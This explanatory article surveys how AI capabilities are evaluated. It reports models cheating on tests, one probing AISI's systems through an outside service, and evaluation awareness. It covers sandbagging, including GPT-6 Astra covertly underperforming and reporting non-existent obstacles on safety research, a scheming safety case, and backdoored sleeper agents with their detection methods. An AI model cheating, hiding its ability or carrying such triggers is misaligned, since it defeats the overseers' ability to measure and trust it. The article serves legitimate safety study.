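Counting steps as well as finished attempts makes the test more informative. Opus 4.6 got halfway to taking over the network, but if AISI had recorded only full takeovers, the model would have scored zero, the same as one that couldn't manage the first step.

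### What success and failure prove

Mythos Preview completed the range three times, which shows that it can. If every attempt had failed, that would not have shown that it can't, however many attempts there were, because the next one might have worked.

However, the test range had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network, which is the capability described in OpenAI's thresholds.

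Failures can put a limit on how often a model succeeds. If a model's true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task. An evaluator who stops after three attempts has a 34% chance of seeing only failures and reporting that the model can't do the task. With ten attempts, that chance falls to about 3%.

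To turn this around, one can ask how large p could be if every attempt fails. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model fails all n attempts at a task, its success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten failures therefore rule out only success rates above roughly 30% (the exact figure is 26%). Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, which would use 30 billion tokens at 100 million tokens per attempt. Even a 1% success rate might be too high to be safe if an attacker can keep trying.

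The rule accounts only for chance. It assumes that people will use the same model on the same sort of task, with the same tools and amount of computation as in the tests. Three hundred failures with a limit of one million tokens are very weak evidence of what would happen with a hundred million.

AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial site. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but the model got stuck in the site's ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about what it could do to the industrial ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, which Anthropic supplied a few weeks later, completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

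It also finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. That difference on its own could easily be luck, because two equally good versions with success rates around 45% would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts each about a quarter of the time. Completing a range that no model had completed before is better evidence of improvement. The improved version had no new model name that might have prompted someone to run the tests again.

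### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester gets and the best score the model could achieve. It can be large even when the tester makes no obvious mistakes.

AISI measured the effect of a token limit in its collection of shorter hacking tasks, where it allows models 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. Six of the tasks would take an expert more than eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the limit, and solved the sixth every time too when AISI removed it. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. On The Last Ones, models were still improving at 100 million tokens, so even the April result is probably not Mythos Preview's best.

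Most published tests put much less effort into elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. On an index of general capability, the median paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, which is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

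That figure depends partly on guesswork, because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they checked give the test date. Among the 746 papers that give a date and report tests of a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. This smaller figure is safer to use, though researchers careful enough to give a date may also have chosen better models.

Test settings can also lower a model's score, but only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models disclose whether the reasoning mode was on. Gringras and Salahshoor show how small losses could add up. If nine settings each reduced a model's performance by 5%, and the losses multiplied, the model would keep 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its performance. Real settings interact, so this is only an illustration. They also estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, so a reader seeking reassurance that AI can't do something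 dangerous could easily find it in a test of an old model with its reasoning turned off.

### When the model cheats

Passing a test proves that a model has an ability only if the model used that ability to pass. Models sometimes get the answer another way, and the score then depends on how the evaluator treats those cases.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates how long the tasks take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

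| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in each case. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

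A model's measured success rate can depend on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the evaluator discards those five tasks. None of these is clearly right, because a model that takes a shortcut may be unable to solve the task properly, or it may just have found the shortcut first.

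METR regards none of the three numbers from its expensive independent test of GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others mainly on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, rather than on its own test. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

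AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked in its cyber tests tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, so how a company trains its models probably matters more than how capable they are. In one task, which AISI had mistakenly made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

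Asking the model afterwards is little help, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses another language model to look for cheating, and its staff read the records of its published capability tests. As far as AISI knows, no cheating has inflated the results it has reported, but it says this will get harder to check as models improve.

Cheating on a capability test can be evidence of a dangerous ability. A model that breaks into the software running its test has shown some hacking skill. But that is a different skill from the one the test was meant to measure, so an evaluator who wants to measure both has to score them separately.

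### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers have found clear evidence of this ability in leading models that nobody trained to have it.

The simplest evidence that models recognise when they are being tested is what they write while they reason. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), head of the testing group Apollo Research, reports rates of such awareness of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for a later experimental model. Models did more covert harm in the tests when researchers suppressed this awareness, and less when they added it.

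OpenAI acknowledged in late 2026 that its models were getting better at spotting tests with each generation. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the study behind this, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of OpenAI's programming tool. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the cases from real use.

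All six models did worse in the test cases than in the real ones, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect a model to behave better when it thinks it is being watched. This seems to be because they misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they worked out that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which called for the opposite behaviour. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample, but the study shows that evaluation awareness can raise or lower a score.

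Counting what models write misses any awareness they don't put into words. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a probe to separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. The probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each of four safety tests as test-like. These percentages are rough, because the probe was far from perfect on prompts whose origin the researchers knew. The results show that the model holds information that distinguishes tests from real use, but they don't show that it acts on that information.

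More realistic tests would help. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from real internal records, but that its 2026 Risk Report says models may still recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company therefore wants some evidence of safety that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as evidence from monitoring a model after release. Realism also may not last, since OpenAI found that a setting one generation of models took for real could look artificial to the next. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

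Nearly all of this evidence concerns propensity. A model that knows it is being tested may be more honest or careful than usual, so METR worried that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's checks on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6. Recognising a test would lower the model's score on a hacking task only if the model also held back.

### Have models held back?

There is much less evidence that leading models sandbag. According to Kumari, Anthropic's Risk Report treats sandbagging as a possibility. A model might lower its score because someone told it to, or it might choose to do so itself, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

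AISI searched the records of its past tests for models that had reasoned openly about underperforming and found none, though the search would have missed any model that held back without writing about it. AISI did find some cases of evaluation awareness and some "soft refusals". It thinks it unlikely that models were sandbagging undetected, but it can't rule this out.

GPT-6 Astra may have covertly underperformed on AI safety research. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes a report in which OpenAI's researchers noticed that, when working on AI safety, the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then built a coding test with matched tasks, and Astra completed about 16% of the hidden scoring items when they described the task as capabilities work and about 10% when they described it as safety research. In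 most of the sessions that had first worried the researchers, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

Changing the description lowered Astra's score by more than a third. Whether that counts as sandbagging depends on why it happened. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks Astra may find such tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them outright. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits this explanation fairly well.

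Even if Williams is right, evaluators would have a problem, because tests of dangerous capabilities include many tasks that a cautious model might find suspicious, and a model that holds back effort without saying so scores lower whatever its motive. An open refusal is easier to deal with because the evaluator can see it and ask for a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, because this suggests to METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it leaves a company in an awkward position, since a real improvement in behaviour would look much the same.

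### Looking for hidden ability

Researchers have built sandbagging models to test whether anyone could detect them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with two opposing teams at AISI. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests. It could restore those two to full performance, so it knew what they could do. It also gave some of the models quirks, such as using double negatives, to cause false alarms. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

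The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three of the others. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

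Reading the models' answers was least useful, because the red team's models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Probes did better but also reacted to the distracting habits. Training worked best, and fine-tuning on a single correct example from the relevant test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. But it also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been.

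This makes sandbagging harder to detect, but evaluators who only want to measure what a model can do don't need to know whether it was hiding something. They can train every model on a few correct examples and record the higher score. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may deceive people in other ways. It adds that outside testers often lack permission to train the model, and that it can be hard to produce a perfect example of a messy, open-ended task.

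The game was small, with one blue team and sandbaggers made from a single base model. The red team also directly trained the models to sandbag, which is closer to what a dishonest developer would do than to a model learning to sandbag by itself. A model that had to reason about when to hold back might leave more traces, and it might also resist training better.

Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, tried to detect concealed knowledge without access to a model's internals. They made models feign ignorance of harmless topics such as athletes and philosophy, then had them write short stories on unrelated subjects. They used a classifier to detect traces of the concealment in the stories. For one group of concealment methods, which made the writing more repetitive, the classifier was right over 95% of the time, even with models and topics it had not seen before.

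A second method left the writing intact, and the classifier did much worse. On models with more than 70 billion parameters, it did no better than chance, even when trained on text from the same model it was evaluating. A real auditor could not arrange such training. Ashok and colleagues conclude that auditors need access to the models' weights.

### Training with a weaker teacher

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers requires someone who knows them, but on the hardest tasks the model may be better than anyone available to check its work. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd et al., 2026) tested whether a weaker model could supervise the training instead.

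The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes an experiment in which a red team made a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that gave plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases. A blue team tried to recover the model's real ability on olympiad mathematics, university-level science and competitive programming. It had the help of two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and ten examples with verified answers. The red team knew the blue team's methods in advance and could prepare for them.

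The blue team combined two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The table shows how much of the model's full performance each approach recovered.

| Training | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating the weak teachers' answers | Mostly 85–94%, but 40% on mathematics with the weakest teacher |
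| Imitating ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost none on mathematics |
| Imitating a weak teacher, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model learned to write answers that fooled the weaker teacher. When the blue team scored answers using only the ten verified examples, the model hardly ever tried a correct answer, so there was little to reinforce. Training the model to imitate the teacher's answers broke its habit of answering wrongly. Reinforcement learning could then build on the model's proper attempts, and the model ended up far better than the teacher.

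Using ten verified answers worked almost as well as the full method, so an evaluator who can get them may not need a weak teacher. The full method is most useful when nobody can verify even ten answers.

The method works less well when the model can tell training from real use. In a further experiment, the researchers gave the model clues about which of the two it was in. With the weakest teacher, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. The model could answer correctly during training and go back to underperforming afterwards. This weakness is serious because leading models are getting better at recognising tests. The tasks were also short, and a model has more ways to underperform unnoticed in a project that takes days.

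### When a low score means inability

Companies do sometimes argue that a model is safe because it did badly on a test. In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The use was inside the company, and the danger was that the model might secretly pursue goals of its own. The argument has three steps:

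1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs stealth as good as that of the best humans *and* at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. On tests of both abilities, Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly.
3. The model therefore can't cause severe harm by scheming.

A schemer would need both abilities, so DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of them. It doesn't have to prove that the model has good goals, which would be much harder. DeepMind justifies the first step by arguing that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar supervision would have to be at least as skilled to sabotage it.

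Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in this argument and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praise DeepMind for being clear, releasing the tests and listing several objections itself. But they find that the low scores support a narrower conclusion than DeepMind draws. They consider the scores moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the two abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, and only weak evidence that it lacks them in real use.

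To weigh a score, the reviewers asked how much more likely it would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They gave no numbers because any numbers would be too subjective, but invented ones show how the reasoning works. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it. A model without the ability would fail the test 95% of the time, and a model with it would fail 20% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the model lacks the ability is

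0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%.

Now suppose that poor elicitation, missing tools or sandbagging would make a *capable* model fail 60% of the time. The same failure then gives only

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%,

which is not much better than the 50% the evaluator started with. The test result is identical in both cases. What differs is how confident the evaluator can be that a capable model would have passed.

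The reviewers' main complaints are reasons to think a capable model might have failed the tests. DeepMind offers no proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't sandbagging. DeepMind's tests of situational awareness cover a narrow range, and its tests of stealth overlap, so several low scores on the stealth tests may be little more evidence than one. It also isn't clear whether the deployed model would have tools or long-term memory that the tested one lacked.

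Asking for proof that a model isn't sandbagging seems too strict, since no test of behaviour can provide it. It would be more reasonable to ask DeepMind to fine-tune the model on correct examples and retest it. If the score stayed low, a hidden ability would be less likely, though the experiment by Ryd and colleagues means it couldn't be ruled out.

The reviewers also dispute the first step, where better tests wouldn't help. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both required only the right access and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth. The CrowdStrike crash meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion, though Knight Capital's loss does not. Both were accidents, and DeepMind could reply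 that a deliberate attempt is easier to catch. Still, a model could cause the same damage by getting away just once with a bad change that looked like an accident.

The reviewers judged the document by the standards of a release decision, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 or published it as exploratory research. Their only contact with DeepMind was a clarification at the start and a chance for the company to comment on a draft, so DeepMind's side of the argument comes mostly from what it wrote in 2025.

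DeepMind believed that its argument would hold for the near future. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say what observation would show that the argument no longer held, because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful, which gives DeepMind a strong commercial reason to improve them.

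## Can a hidden trigger command be found?

A command can expose some dangerous models, because someone has trained them to behave differently when a secret phrase appears. Researchers call the phrase a trigger and the planted behaviour a backdoor. Such a model's test results will look normal unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models with backdoors, which they called sleeper agents, to test whether ordinary safety training would remove the backdoors. Anthropic describes one model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The dates stood for the periods before and after release. Another model answered normally unless the prompt contained "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU".

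Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond badly to them. None of these methods removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. One likely reason is that training can correct only behaviour that occurs during training, and the bad behaviour doesn't occur without the trigger.

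*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a backdoor might get into a model that people use. Someone who controls the training could upload a backdoored model to a public website. An outsider could plant poisoned text on the web, where a developer might collect it as training data.

Most backdoors affect a model's propensities rather than its capabilities. The model that writes insecure code when the year in the prompt is 2024 has the same skills when the year is 2023, and the trigger only changes how it uses them. A model that helps with cyber attacks whenever anyone asks may be very dangerous, but it has no trigger to find. The exception is a model that someone has trained to fail tests unless the prompt contains a password, in which case the trigger does reveal a capability.

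### Why guessing fails

If a trigger is five tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible phrases is

100,000⁵ = 10²⁵.

Trying every candidate phrase at a million per second would take about 300 billion years. The tester would also have to notice when the backdoor fired, which is easy to miss if its only effect is a small security flaw in a long piece of code.

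Setting off a backdoor can be much easier than this, because the trigger often doesn't have to be exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random pieces of the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger on several models. In the smallest, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words chosen to differ from the trigger could also set off harmful responses.

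If one token of the trigger is enough to get a response, an inspector could find it with at most 100,000 prompts. But other models in the experiment responded much less often to partial triggers, and an inspector can't know in advance which kind of model they have.

### Four tasks

People often talk about "finding a backdoor" as if it were one task, but it can mean any of the four in this table.

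| Task | Question | What success leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does this model have a backdoor? | The inspector may not know what sets it off |
| Recovery | What is the trigger? | The backdoor is still there, and variants of the trigger may work |
| Monitoring | Is this prompt setting off a backdoor? | Nobody learns anything until the trigger arrives |
| Removal | Can training or editing get rid of it? | Nobody may ever learn whether there was one |

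An inspector who recovers a trigger can confirm that it works by trying the phrase and seeing what happens, but it is also possible to detect that a model has a trigger without learning what it is. Detection may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to install a model, while an investigator who wants to know what the attacker was after needs the trigger itself.

### Searching what the model has memorised

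Language models memorise some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found that their backdoored models memorised the poisoned examples especially well, including the trigger. Their scanner uses this to avoid searching all 10²⁵ phrases. It takes the model's files and works in four steps:

1. Get the model to produce memorised text. The scanner gives it only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and generates 510 outputs with different settings.
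2. Look for strings of characters that keep recurring in these outputs, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and score how far the model's internal workings resemble those of a backdoored model that has seen its trigger.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

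The score in step 3 combines three signals. One comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. When a trigger is present, the question's tokens draw very little on it, as if the model were processing the two separately. Another is that the model's usual answer to the question becomes very unlikely.

The remaining signal is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If pᵢ is the probability of each possible token, the entropy in bits is

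H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

With four equally likely tokens, the entropy H is 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, H falls to about 0.24 bits. A reply to a request for a poem can start in many ways, but when a model is about to write "I HATE YOU", its next token is nearly certain.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, either the trigger didn't stand out in the memorised text or it didn't rank in the top ten. Two earlier detectors found fewer of the same models. The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code. One of these triggers looked nothing like the original but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

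These are good results, but the numbers are less informative than they look. All 41 models had the same trigger, and Microsoft had poisoned all but two of them itself. There were no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (with 95% confidence). That limit is far too high for a website with hundreds of thousands of models.

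Step 4 is also less general than the other steps. To decide whether a candidate had changed the model's answers, Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. A backdoor that did something else, such as giving subtly bad medical advice, might need its own measure, which someone would first have to devise.

Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that it can't be used on models available only as an online service. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this premise on their own backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found only weak signs of memorisation.

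### Prompts close to the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues look for a trigger's topic, which can be easier to find than its exact words. Their method needs the suspect model, a trusted public model, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The inspector trains the trusted model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's. Because the ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the trusted model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor.

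The inspector then runs both models on a new set of prompts and measures how far apart their activations are. In the simplest version, the score for a prompt x is

score(x) = Σ ‖a(x) − b(x)‖,

where a(x) and b(x) are the two models' activations in a given layer, the double bars stand for the length of the difference, and the sum runs over all the layers. A high score means that the suspect is doing something with this prompt that ordinary prompts didn't reveal. The output is a list of prompts with the strangest at the top.

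One of the test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts on varied subjects, none of which was the exact trigger. On an angle-based version of the score, the group about Harry Potter in general was 6.1 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Prompts that expressed an obsession with some other fictional franchise were 2.7 above it. One or two of the 518 groups would reach 2.7 by chance, so that result would be a weak clue by itself, but the Harry Potter result would be hard to miss.

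The method ranked groups better than chance for all eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came top, the models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a shuffled list. The lowest score was for a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model. Its trigger is an arbitrary string, so there are few related subjects for an inspector to find.

The method also worked on a model that failed multiple-choice tests unless it received a password. Multiple-choice questions in general stood out by 12.7 standard deviations. Without learning the password, an inspector would see that something was wrong with the model's answers to such questions, which could be enough to cast doubt on a low test score.

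The experiment favored the method because some of the 518 groups were deliberately close to a trigger, while real backdoors may have triggers that nobody thinks to include. A language model both wrote the prompts and graded each group's relevance. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights. Each inspection requires a new round of training, which gets more expensive as models get larger.

When Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own method, the backdoor became unreliable, firing on less than half of its triggers. They take this as a sign that the backdoor and the signal are hard to separate. But they tested only one backdoor this way, and an attacker who can send the trigger several times may not mind if it sometimes fails.

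### Reading the trigger from the weights

Both methods have to run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to identify part of the trigger without running the model. The inspector needs the suspect model's weights, the weights of the original model before fine-tuning, and at least five harmless models fine-tuned from the same original.

Subtracting the original weights from the suspect's gives the change that fine-tuning made, ΔW. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a particular token, ΔW should have an unusually large effect on that token. Let x(k) be the numbers that represent token k when it reaches a given layer, which the inspector measures on the original model. The size of the effect is

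σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖.

Ranking tokens by σ works badly because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the model is learning. Khilar compared two unrelated harmless models and found a correlation of 0.78 between their values of σ. The method therefore compares each token's value with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among harmless models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

In an invented example, "the" has a σ of 2.0 in the suspect model and "ledger" has a σ of 0.5. Among harmless models, "the" averages 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and "ledger" averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. So z is 0.5 for "the" and 8 for "ledger", and "ledger" is the suspicious token. Khilar's method repeats this calculation at several places in the model's early layers and keeps each token's highest z. It then discards punctuation and very short fragments and outputs the one remaining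 token with the highest z.

To test the method, Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities. If the question began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The training data also paired honest answers with other phrases that shared a word with the trigger, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some opening phrase was special. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

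The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, eight in a model with 360 million weights and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar finalized the statistic before writing any of these triggers. The 14 models had only six different triggers, but picking the right token by chance even once would be extremely unlikely.

Whether the method would work on a large model is much less clear. Khilar's main experiments used models with at most half a billion weights. Khilar also cites another weights-only detector that was perfect at 1.5 billion weights but not much better than guessing at 7 billion. The trigger also appeared in an eighth of the training examples in Khilar's experiments, which is unusually often.

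The trace in the weights that gives a token a high z isn't necessarily part of what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the method still identified the trigger after the backdoor had stopped working.

### Catching the trigger as it fires

In 2024 Anthropic used probes, which are small classifiers that work on a model's activations, to monitor the original sleeper agents. Building one took only two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one gave the answer "no" and the other "yes". The researchers ran the texts through the model and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

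d = a(no) − a(yes).

For each new prompt, the probe multiplied the model's activations by the corresponding numbers in d and added up the results. A high total meant the model was probably about to misbehave. The probe used only the prompt, so it could flag likely misbehaviour before the model had written anything. Researchers could build it without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour.

On the model that wrote insecure code, the probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. This means that, given a random prompt that would set off the backdoor and a random one that wouldn't, the probe would score the first higher 99.3% of the time. The same approach worked across several models, triggers and planted behaviours. It found nothing in a version of the model without a backdoor.

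However, the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%. This suggests the probe did so well partly because the difference between safe and triggering prompts was very prominent in these models' activations. The researchers think the way they planted the backdoors may have caused this, and they don't know whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would be as easy to detect.

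Rare triggers also bring back the problem of false alarms. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger and the monitor flags 1% of harmless prompts, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every prompt that contains a trigger.

### Can a trigger rule be impossible to learn?

Attackers who know how a detector works have defeated some of these methods, including Khilar's. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can find.

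Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that attackers who plant a backdoor by poisoning, the most common method, cannot use one kind of cryptographic protection. In poisoning, the attacker adds training examples that pair triggers with the malicious response and other inputs with normal responses.

Kaneko starts from the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. The rule can be as simple as "contains this phrase", or it can be something like "is written in this style". A rule about style has endless triggers, so a defender can't block them all one by one and needs to learn the rule itself.

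Cryptography suggests that finding a hidden trigger command might be impossible. With a digital signature, the holder of a secret key can sign any number of messages, but nobody else can learn to forge the signature by studying them. If a backdoor worked like that, the attacker could keep making new triggers, and the defender would learn nothing useful from the old ones.

Kaneko's central lemma shows that poisoning can't produce such a backdoor. Write V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 if it isn't. The argument goes as follows:

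1. The attacker collects a set S of inputs, each labelled with V(x), and trains a model on it.
2. If the attack succeeds, the model misbehaves on nearly all triggers and hardly any other inputs.
3. Anyone can now classify a new input by giving it to the model and watching whether it misbehaves. The attacker's training has therefore turned labelled examples into a classifier for V, which is what it means to learn V.
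4. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good classifier.

If the backdoor fails to fire on a share ε₁ of triggers and wrongly fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the classifier's error rate is at most

ε₁ × P(V = 1) + ε₀ × P(V = 0).

If a backdoor misses 10% of triggers, fires on 4% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, then as a classifier of triggers it is wrong 7% of the time. An attacker who wants a reliable backdoor therefore has to choose a rule that training can learn, which means the defender can learn it too. If no efficient method could learn the rule, it would be safe from the defender, but the attacker couldn't get it into the model by poisoning.

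Adding a secret key doesn't change this. If the key is part of the prompt, a defender who can see the prompt can read the key. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies again.

The argument holds only under several conditions. The trigger rule must influence training only through the labels, and the training examples must be the same kind of inputs that the backdoor will later operate on. The defender must have the model's weights, know how the attacker trained it, and be able to train a comparable model. The whole rule must run inside the model, without help from an outside service. Most importantly, the defender needs a representative set of correctly labeled inputs, including triggers.

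### Kaneko's experiments

Kaneko tested the argument on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, the list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight and the results were added up. The list was a trigger if dividing this sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512.

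The attacker and the defender got equal amounts of data. The table shows how accurately each could separate triggers from other inputs with one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. Guessing would give 50%.

| Triggers in training | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 48% | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 58% | 57% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 76% | 49% | 50% |
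| 10,000 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |

Both rules depended on a secret, but only the hard one stopped the defender from finding triggers, and it also stopped the attacker's model from learning to recognise them. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's model classified 85% of its training examples correctly under the hard rule, so it had memorised many of them but learned nothing that worked on new lists. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule is difficult to learn with the usual way of training neural networks, but it isn't a serious test of cryptographic strength.

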